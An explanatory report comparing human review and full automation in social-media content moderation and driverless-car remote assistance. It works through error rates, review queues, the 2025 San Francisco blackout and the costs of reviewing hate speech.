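# Human review and full automation in content moderation and driving

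## Where humans sit in automated decisions

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules about what its users may post. Automated driving is the operation of a road vehicle by software. In both fields, machines now make most of the individual decisions. Facebook users alone publish about 60 billion posts a month, according to a 2023 figure from the company's reports cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Waymo's driverless taxis provide more than 400,000 rides a week, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). No workforce could check every post or lane change. But people still write the rules, answer queries from the software and hear complaints. The dispute over how far to automate is mostly about which of these jobs can be eliminated.

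### A post goes through moderation

Suppose someone uploads an image with a false claim about public health to Facebook or Instagram. One check compares the image with material that Meta, which owns both platforms, has already ruled against. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with three similar images. One has a misleading headline, another is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar across the top, and the third looks almost identical but has two words changed, which makes the headline accurate. Matching that is too loose removes the accurate version and millions of other posts that break no rules, while overly strict matching misses the screenshot because of the menu bar.

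If a post matches nothing, a model called a classifier scores how likely it is to break a particular rule, such as the one against hate speech. A separate enforcement system uses the score to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. The common design, as Lykouris and Weng describe it, has two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, keeps up those that score below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same approach, with automatic removal where the system is "near-certain". Passing an uncertain case to a person is called escalation, or deferral in the technical literature.

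Meta (2024) ranks the posts awaiting human review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. Reviewers can judge some posts, such as those with nudity, at a glance. Other decisions depend on who is talking to whom, and Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as the example. Those posts go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them on to specialists. Each decision a reviewer makes becomes training data for the software. Reports from users feed into the same system, and when the software can analyse a reported post, it decides the case without a human.

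The last stage is the appeal, in which a user can contest the removal of a post or account. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

The same document announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", and the human role in the middle of the process is shrinking fast. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the newer tools run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that these models had replaced half of all human review requests by June. For some kinds of content, Meta was aiming for nine in ten by the end of the year. In late November, Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation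 Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reported complaints from Meta employees that the new systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta rejects the criticism and says that in its tests the systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers.

### A driverless car makes a trip

A Waymo car drives with nobody at the wheel and, for long stretches, without any human involvement. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how the car can get help at a construction site where cones are arranged in an unusual pattern. The car's software sends a question to an agent in an operations centre, asking which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live camera images and a 3D model of what the car perceives, rewinds the images if necessary, and answers. In harder situations, the agent can tell the car to use a certain lane or propose a path. The software evaluates the answer using its own continuous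 readings of the road. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of such situations without assistance.

Remote assistance is advice that a distant person gives a driverless car on request, without steering or braking it. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests. If the software determines that stopping is safest, the car stops, even after receiving advice. It may set off again by itself, or roadside staff may have to drive it away. Among the remote staff, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

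Other companies set different limits on what remote staff can do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely, and that if a truck's request goes unanswered, it will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), which collects answers from seven companies.

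SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American safety research group IIHS, explains the three that matter here. At Level 2, which includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, the car does part of the driving and a human driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3, the car can drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's cars, the car drives itself within set conditions and needs no one ready to take over, so it has to bring itself to a safe stop when something fails. As ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported, in July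 2026 US regulators began clearing some robotaxis to run without a steering wheel, which makes it impossible for a passenger to take over.

### Five jobs for a person

A human is *in the loop* when they must make or confirm each decision before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when they watch the machine act by itself and can step in. *Full automation* means nobody makes, confirms or watches the individual decision before it takes effect, though people may still set the rules, audit the results and hear appeals.

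Definitions of a human "in the loop" vary. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) summarises the definition used by the European Union's expert group on AI, which requires only that a person *can* intervene in every decision cycle. The group also has a third category, the human in command, for someone who oversees the whole system and decides when to use it. The stricter definition, which replaces "can" with "must", is more useful for assessing what a reviewer adds, because people who can review a decision often don't.

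Talk of "human oversight" tends to run together five separate jobs:

- **Approving each case.** Nothing happens until a person agrees. This is the human in the loop.
- **Supervising live.** The driver of a Level 2 car does this, and so does a safety driver in a robotaxi under test. It is the human on the loop.
- **Handling escalated cases.** The person sees what the machine passes on and nothing else.
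- **Hearing appeals.** The decision has already taken effect, and somebody has objected to it.
- **Auditing samples.** The person checks a selection of past decisions to learn how often the system goes wrong, usually too late to help anyone in the sample.

Escalation makes the labels awkward to apply to whole systems, so they work better case by case. A platform with two thresholds has a human in the loop for removals from the middle band and full automation on either side of it. Saying that the platform "keeps humans in the loop" is true but means very little unless we know how wide the band is.

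Appeals and audits are compatible with full automation because neither requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Meta tests its models against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers before deployment and tracks their accuracy afterwards. Aurora records and reviews remote assistance sessions.

### Counting mistakes

A false positive is an action against something harmless, such as removing a permitted post. A false negative is a missed harmful case, such as leaving up a post that breaks the rules. In a hypothetical example, a system checks 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless posts.

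| | System removes | System leaves up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 (false positives) | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

*Recall* is the share of violations that the system flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are truly violations, here 900 of 1,890, or about 48%. So a system that is right about 99% of harmless posts is still wrong in more than half of its removals. This happens because the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are truly violations, is only 1%. There are so many more harmless posts than violations that a 1% error rate among them produces 990 wrong flags, more than the 900 correct ones. If 10% of the posts broke the rules, the same system's precision would be about 91%. A platform can also lower its threshold and remove posts on weaker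 suspicion, which raises recall but usually lowers precision.

In driving, an automated car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag has produced a false positive, and one that fails to detect a cyclist has produced a false negative. Outsiders rarely see these events, so most comparisons between automated cars and people set the cars' crashes per mile against a human benchmark, the crash rate of people driving under comparable conditions.

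### Three awkward cases

A robotaxi that relies on a person to confirm what it has detected may not be fully automated. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes such a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped, as state law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

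By Waymo's description, nobody was in the loop, because the software can use or reject any advice. Yet the car had already done the right thing by itself, and it moved off after a human gave it a wrong answer. Markey's office cites the incident to challenge the companies' uniform assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. A single case cannot show how often bad advice gets through, but it does show that software able to reject bad advice may fail to do so when it matters. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the question is whether the car and assistant together are safe enough. Calling the assistants "drivers" stretches the word, since they neither steer nor brake, but Koopman seems right about what to measure.

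The trip is best described as fully automated up to the prompt, which turned one moment of it into an escalated case where a person supplied the fact that mattered. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, comes closer to having a human in the loop, because its agents can approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, though the software must still validate the approval. Nobody outside the industry can say how much driving depends on such help, because all seven companies declined to tell Markey's office how often their staff provide it.

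The removal that a user can appeal is easier. If no person saw the post before it came down, that was full automation, and the appeal is a repair. Appeals also reach only one kind of mistake reliably, since the author of a harmful post that the software missed has no reason to complain. Nor does an appeal always mean a human: Vargas Penagos found Meta's first reports under EU platform law unclear on whether people or machines handled them. (What the law entitles a user to is a separate question.)

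A reviewer who approves everything is still in the loop, by the logic of SAE's driving standard. The standard defines roles by design, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver while neglecting it. Legal scholars use a more critical term, "quasi-automation", for arrangements in which people have only nominal control. Both descriptions can be true, because being in the loop means having a place in the procedure, whether or not the review catches mistakes. A high approval rate doesn't show whether the review is effective either. A reviewer who approves all 1,890 removals in the table above lets 990 mistakes through, but the same habit would do little damage with a system that was almost always right. Someone has to know how many of the machine's decisions were wrong to distinguish a reviewer who approves without checking from one who has little to correct.

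### Time, agreement and undoing

Moderation and driving share this vocabulary but differ in ways that affect every comparison between them. The first difference is how long a decision can wait. People go on seeing a post while it waits for a reviewer, a harm that Lykouris and Weng include in their model, but the delay is often tolerable. A car in traffic may have only tenths of a second. Waymo reports a median one-way delay between car and agent of about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad, and the agent then has to look, understand and reply. Remote staff can therefore help a car that has stopped or can safely stop, but they cannot brake for it when a child runs into the road.

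People also disagree about what counts as an error, much more in moderation than in driving. In May 2023 a politician told Pakistan's parliament that public officials, himself included, should face "hanging". Vargas Penagos recounts that Meta's systems flagged a video of the speech 45 times. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke the rules on incitement. Specialists agreed with the reviewer who found no violation, as did the Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions. Any figure for precision or recall in moderation therefore depends on whose judgement is treated as correct.

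Crashes leave physical evidence, but analysts still have to define which ones count. Until a change in 2025, US rules required companies to report even a driverless car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes on public roads and judged only 22% serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. Analysts can disagree about how serious a crash must be to count, but once they set a threshold, they can apply it to both humans and machines.

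Finally, a platform can restore a wrongly removed post, though it may no longer be timely. Leaving a harmful post up is harder to correct, because people may already have seen a threat or shared a video thousands of times. Much of what moderation gets wrong can still be reversed, whereas the only remedy after a collision is compensation.

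## Why human review runs out at scale

As a platform or fleet grows, human review is limited by throughput, the number of cases reviewers can decide in a given time, and by delay, the time before someone decides a particular case. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput fairly predictably but shortens delay only up to a point, and some driving decisions must be made faster than any remote person could make them.

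### Facebook's arithmetic

For April to June 2023, Facebook reported about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month, according to Lykouris and Weng. If each reviewer works 160 hours a month, together they have about 8.6 billion seconds, or 0.14 seconds per post. If a decision takes 30 seconds, they can check 288 million posts a month, about 0.5% of the total. Checking every post at that speed would take some 3.1 million reviewers, whose wages at $20 an hour would total about $120 billion a year. Meta has since moved much of this work to software, so reviewers probably have even less time per post today.

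Almost all posts are harmless and don't need checking, so the division shows less than it seems to. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimate that on one day in 2022 about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. A workforce able to check 0.5% of all posts would have time to check every hateful one if it knew which they were. Without any sorting, a reviewer would have to read about 345 tweets to find a hateful one, which takes three and a half hours at 100 tweets an hour. What a given number of reviewers can achieve therefore depends heavily on how well the software chooses what they see.

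### Why nobody can brake from a distance

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, when a child steps off the kerb. Someone in a remote centre is already watching the camera images and takes 1.5 seconds to react. Waymo reports a delay of 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres, which adds 0.3 seconds. The car therefore travels 24 metres before it starts to brake, or about 27 metres if the centre is abroad.

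The reaction time is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Someone who reacted in one second would still lose 17 metres. A better network wouldn't change much either, since the connection accounts for only 4 of the 24 metres and the person for the other 20.

In its 2026 investigation of remote assistance, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. The one-way averages it received ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. It found no study or federal standard that sets a latency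 limit for remote *assistance*, and concludes that each company has in effect chosen its own.

The complaint about regulation is fair, though latency is probably the least important part of the delay. When a car has stopped in front of some traffic cones, a half-second lag in the answer matters little compared with a ten-minute wait for someone to look at the request. How long requests wait depends on how many there are, and all seven companies withheld that number from Markey's office.

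The investigation also found that about half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas and needs only a local driving licence, which no other company in the group allows. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation. Licences and latency affect the quality of an answer but have little to do with whether enough people are on duty to give one.

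However many people a company employs, distant staff can therefore take only the cases that can wait, and cases that wait form a queue.

### Waiting times near full load

In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one person handles them one at a time. If λ is the average number of requests arriving per minute and μ is the average number the person can handle per minute, the average time from request to answer is

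W = 1 / (μ − λ)

as long as λ is smaller than μ. For an agent who needs 30 seconds per request, so that μ is 2, the formula gives these waits:

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 1.98 | 99% | 50 minutes |

From the first row to the last, demand roughly doubles but the wait grows fiftyfold. Requests come in bunches, and an agent who is idle during a quiet spell cannot work on requests that haven't arrived yet. The less idle time there is, the longer each bunch takes to clear. At two requests a minute or more, the backlog and the average wait grow without limit for as long as the demand lasts.

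A team can work closer to its limit than one person can before waits grow long, because each request can go to whoever is free. But the backlog still grows if requests keep arriving faster than the team can handle them. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can handle about 140 a minute.

These request rates are invented because no company publishes its own. On a normal day, each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour. The resulting 50 requests a minute keep about 25 of the 70 agents busy, and almost nobody waits. Then the traffic lights fail in one city, and each of the 700 cars there sends a request after every three minutes of driving. Those cars alone now send 233 requests a minute, but the agents can handle only 140, so the backlog at first grows by 93 a minute.

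A car that is waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once enough of the fleet is standing still. With these numbers, that happens when 420 cars are driving and 280 are stationary, each for about two minutes at a time. If the agents then start to need a full minute per request, twice as long as before, because the junctions on their screens are full of stopped traffic, capacity falls to 70 requests a minute. The wait more than triples to seven minutes, and 490 of the 700 cars stand still.

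The ratio of agents to cars, which features in most news coverage of the subject, means little without the request rate. Seventy agents are plenty for 3,000 cars that run into difficulties independently, because the total number of requests stays fairly steady. An oddly parked truck in Phoenix, for example, has no connection with roadworks in Los Angeles. But the same seventy agents are far too few when hundreds of cars meet the same difficulty within ten minutes.

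### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the car first requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

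Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state body that regulates robotaxi services. Its cars met the first dark signals around noon and had few problems for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose well above the usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

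Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the remaining cars. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams and erratic drivers. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the long waits for confirmation. (It also counts stops and not cars, which some later accounts confuse.)

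San Francisco's emergency services felt the effects. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes three cases from the fire department's records:

- At about 2:20 pm, the first firefighters to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that other units could get through.
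- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire department unit on its way to a working fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first told driverless car companies to avoid the area.

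The hotline was a second queue for human help, and it was overwhelmed on the same evening as the first. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

The city also counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because suspending rides doesn't clear the cars off the street. SFMTA cautions that the count is probably low, since city staff had more urgent things to do than document stalled cars, and that it is hard to separate the trouble the cars caused from the trouble the blackout would have caused anyway.

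Outside experts disagreed about the likely cause. Koopman told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the driving software. He said the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they had trouble. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, first suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, or that the software might have rejected everything the agents suggested. He also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The order in which agents answer therefore matters, because the cars behind cannot move until the one at the front does.

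Waymo attributes the failure to the backlog, and its timeline fits. Operations ran smoothly for several hours and then suddenly collapsed, as a queue does when demand gradually reaches capacity. But the backlog can't explain everything. The car at the substation was in the way almost three hours before requests rose, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, which Waymo does not mention in its accounts. Outsiders cannot determine how much of the failure the backlog caused without the request rates and response times. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, company representatives at a March 2026 hearing declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would increase capacity.

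Smith also argues that Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4 for a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for an agent, in a way that a human driver would not. Where the car waits affects how serious a backlog is. A ten-minute wait inconveniences the passenger if the car pulls over, but it also delays other road users if the car stops at a junction.

Waymo's technical changes mostly reduce the number of requests. The company says the confirmation checks were a precaution from its early deployment, and that it is now adjusting them to its current size. The cars receive information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions with fewer checks. Staff can mark a whole area as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and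 set up a system for prioritizing operational problems.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, told colleagues that Waymo needed a workforce that could expand quickly in an emergency, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Cutting the number of requests cars send to human agents is cheaper than hiring and takes effect across the whole fleet at once. But it also removes a check that Waymo once thought prudent, in the conditions the check was designed for. Removing it is harmless if agents nearly always told cars to go ahead, but riskier if they regularly stopped cars from pulling out in front of somebody. Waymo has not published anything that would show which of these was the case.

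The fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars in October, according to Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, or about 60 cars per agent if staffing had stayed at 70. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo paused its service again in November 2026, after a storm flooded streets in San Francisco and several robotaxis got stuck and held up traffic. Nobody has linked that episode to a shortage of agents. But a flood, like a blackout, stops many cars at once for the same reason, and the city has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can cope with an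 earthquake.

### What more reviewers would have done on Twitter

Waymo's shortage lasted an evening, but on a large platform a shortage can be permanent. Tonneau and colleagues set out to measure one and estimate what fixing it would cost. They started with all 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X). Three trained native speakers judged each tweet in a sample of 540,000, covering eight languages and four countries, against Twitter's own rules on hateful conduct.

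Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Explicit calls for violence were no more likely to be gone than other hateful tweets. Twitter was evidently able to enforce some of its rules, since scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be removed than similar neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

The researchers then tested whether software could have enforced the hate speech rule on its own. No model achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for toxicity, was the best conventional classifier in all eight languages. GPT-5.1, a large language model, had high recall but very low precision. The most common mistake was confusing hate with offensive language that attacked no protected group, such as ordinary swearing. The models also flagged tweets that only quoted or mentioned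 hate.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the same scores were far more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. When hateful tweets are this rare, a model can rank well and still classify badly. Half of them amount to roughly 0.15% of all tweets, so software that removed the whole top 3.2% would be wrong more than 95% of the time and would still miss the other half. A person reading that top slice would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 among all tweets.

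These findings are about particular tools. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and it judged only the text of each tweet from a short definition, without the surrounding conversation or the account's history. Better models with more context may well do better. Even a perfect model would face the obstacle that the human labellers agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

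To see what human reviewers could add, the researchers simulated a system in which software ranks the tweets and reviewers work down the list. The software multiplied each tweet's hate score by its early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes), so that hateful tweets with a growing audience came first. Three reviewers checked each tweet, and each reviewer checked 100 tweets an hour, so one moderator's eight-hour shift provided enough reviews to settle about 267 tweets.

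This system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages with the number of moderators that X reported in 2023, scaled down to the share of their work that concerned hate speech. English, French and German users would have seen meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users would have noticed almost no change.

The simulation also gives the cost of preventing 80% of exposure:

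| Scope | Reviewers per tweet | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| All eight languages | 3 | 7.9% of revenue, about $400 million |
| All eight languages | 1 | 2.6% of revenue, about $130 million |
| English only | 3 | 1.3% of revenue |
| German only | 3 | about $21 million |

Prioritizing review by exposure lowers the cost, because two-thirds of the hateful tweets drew no engagement in their first ten minutes and the most popular 11% drew 80% of the engagement. Reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets regardless of popularity would cost 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists on the platform because of how the company spends its money, not because of technical limits.

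The simulation models throughput but largely ignores delay. It counts all engagement with a reviewed tweet as prevented, although the ranking relies on ten minutes of engagement data. It also assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see. The cost estimate covers only reviewers' wages, not managers, training or offices, and only hate speech, which is one of many things platforms forbid. On the other hand, it assumes three reviewers per tweet, which is more than platforms normally use. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. Even so, it puts the cost of a serious effort in the hundreds of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of the $120 billion it would take to read everything on Facebook.

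### The argument from scale

The usual short form of the argument from scale is that there are too many decisions for people to make, so machines must make them. The full argument has five steps.

1. A large platform or fleet faces more decisions than any workforce could check one by one.
2. Postponing a decision has a cost of its own, because an unreviewed post stays up and a car without an answer stands in the road.
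3. Whatever no person decides in time, the software decides by default.
4. Therefore software must make most of the decisions.
5. Therefore a company is justified in taking people out of the individual decision altogether.

The argument is sound through step 4. No company will hire three million reviewers for one platform, and a post that nobody has looked at is still either visible or not. But step 5 does not follow, because software could make 99% of the decisions while the remaining 1% contained most of the cases where a person's judgement would make a difference. To rule that out, the argument would have to add either that nobody can identify those cases beforehand or that people would decide them no better than the machine. The Twitter results are evidence against the first premise, at least for hate speech. The number of posts has no bearing on the second, which is about reviewers'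 accuracy.

One reply to the argument is that review capacity is a budget choice. Step 1 is true if moderators must check every post, but a platform that sorts its posts needs to check only a small share of them. The moderators in the most expensive version of the simulation would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, roughly 6% of the original tweets in those languages. A company that says it cannot review this many is usually unwilling to pay for it.

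The reply is convincing for English and German but less so for Arabic and Turkish, where the available models rank hate so poorly that reviewers would have to read far more to find it. Those languages account for much of the 7.9% of revenue, which is a lot to spend on one kind of violation. Tonneau and colleagues point out that British law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, so paying for review would be rational. That holds only if the company expects a fine near the maximum. The European Union's ceiling is 6%, and its first fine under the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, was €120 million, imposed on X for breaching transparency rules.

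Another reply accepts that software must choose which posts people see, but holds that people can still decide which ones come down. This works well against false positives, since no post is removed until someone has read it. It protects much less against false negatives, because a hateful tweet that the software ranks too low stays up without anyone having looked at it, so the ranking has in effect decided the case. Even the 80% target accepts that a fifth of the exposure will go unreviewed. A platform willing to pay for the reviewers can therefore promise a human decision on every removal, but not on everything it leaves up.

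Scale is often the wrong argument for automation in driving. A car has to brake for itself because a distant person would react 24 metres too late, even if there were only one driverless car in the world. Scale does matter for remote assistance, but there the budget reply is strong. In the invented example above, 130 agents could handle the surge of 233 requests a minute with a little to spare. Keeping the extra 60 on duty around the clock, at $20 an hour, would cost about $200,000 a week, or 50 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides.

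A reserve of that size would cover a power cut in one city but not an earthquake that stopped several thousand cars at once. If the phone networks failed too, more agents would not help, because the cars' requests would not reach them. The cars would have to get out of the traffic without advice.

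## Choosing which cases a person sees

Software usually chooses which cases reviewers see, based on how likely its own decision is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. The calculation is simple when both are known, but software often estimates its chance of error badly.

### The price of asking

The basic rule comes from research on machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. A machine can guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave it to a person. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow described the best rule, which is to reject a case when guessing has a higher expected penalty than rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version with two possible answers. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should answer when the probability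 of a "yes" is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and reject everything in between.

In moderation, the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose a post breaks the rules with probability p, a miss costs M and a wrong removal costs W. Leaving the post up then has an expected loss of p × M, and removing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × W. Software working alone should choose whichever is smaller. Asking a person costs c, which covers the review itself and the expected loss from the reviewer's own mistakes. Escalation is worthwhile when

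min(p × M, (1 − p) × W) > c

which is the same as saying that p lies between c/M and 1 − c/W. Here is the calculation for a miss cost of 10 and a wrong-removal cost of 5:

| Probability of a violation | Expected loss if left up | Expected loss if removed | Best choice if c = 1 | Best choice if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.75 | Leave up | Leave up |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 4.25 | Ask a person | Leave up |
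| 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Ask a person | Ask a person |
| 0.7 | 7 | 1.5 | Ask a person | Remove |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.5 | Remove | Remove |

At a review cost of 1, people see posts whose probability of breaking the rules is between 0.1 and 0.8. When reviewers are scarce, each extra case delays another, so the real cost of a review rises. At a cost of 2, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.6. The software now removes posts with a 30% chance of being harmless and leaves up posts with a 15% chance of breaking the rules, although the platform's rules haven't changed. Above a cost of 3.33, the range disappears, and letting the software decide every case gives the lowest total cost.

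A miss costs twice as much as a wrong removal, so the closest call is at a probability of one in three and the band isn't centred on 50%. A platform could measure these costs in dollars or any other unit, because only their ratios matter, though some harms are very hard to price.

Using the same cost c for every case is a simplification. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a form of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case, as it would if some posts were long videos and others single sentences. Reviewers' error rates also vary by case. If reviewers get sarcasm wrong as often as the software does, sending them sarcastic posts costs money without reducing errors, even when the software's estimate is very uncertain.

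A branch of machine learning called *learning to defer* addresses this problem by training a system on past cases to predict both the right answer and whether a person would do better. Such a system may keep a case it is likely to get wrong because a person is even more likely to get it wrong. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is always right.

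### When the queue sets the price

Most of this research assumes that asking a person carries a fixed penalty and gets an immediate answer. Lykouris and Weng drop both assumptions. In their model, reviewers are always right, but there is a limited number of them, so posts have to wait for review.

The model divides time into short periods. When a post arrives, the software can identify its type from features such as whether it contains a sensitive word, but not how harmful the individual post is. It immediately keeps or removes the post based on the average harm of that type, and separately decides whether to add the post to the review queue. A reviewer who gets to the post learns its true harm and reverses the first decision if it was wrong. Each post also has a lifetime, after which nobody would look at it and a correction has no effect.

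Using fixed thresholds on average harm to choose cases for review causes two problems. One is that they ignore how much posts of the same type vary. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm and the other half do 0.1 units of good. Their average is exactly on the borderline, but a mistake hardly matters, and guessing loses an average of 0.05 units per post compared with always deciding correctly. In another type, 95% of posts do 1 unit of good and 5% do 10 units of harm. Their average is clearly on the harmless side, so a threshold would leave them all up without review. That loses an average of 0.5 units per post, ten times as much as guessing about the borderline type.

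A fixed band also can't adjust to changes in the number of incoming cases or available reviewers. If it is wide enough to keep reviewers busy on a quiet night, it produces a long queue during an election. Narrowing it to suit the election leaves reviewers idle on quiet nights while the software makes mistakes they could have corrected. The confirmation checks that led to Waymo's backlog during the blackout had the same flaw, because the cars kept sending requests as the wait grew.

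Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed band with a comparison. Let u be the smaller of the two expected losses per period, from keeping the post or from removing it, and let ℓ be the post's lifetime. Without a review, the post loses u × ℓ in total. The software adds it to the queue if

β × u × ℓ ≥ Q

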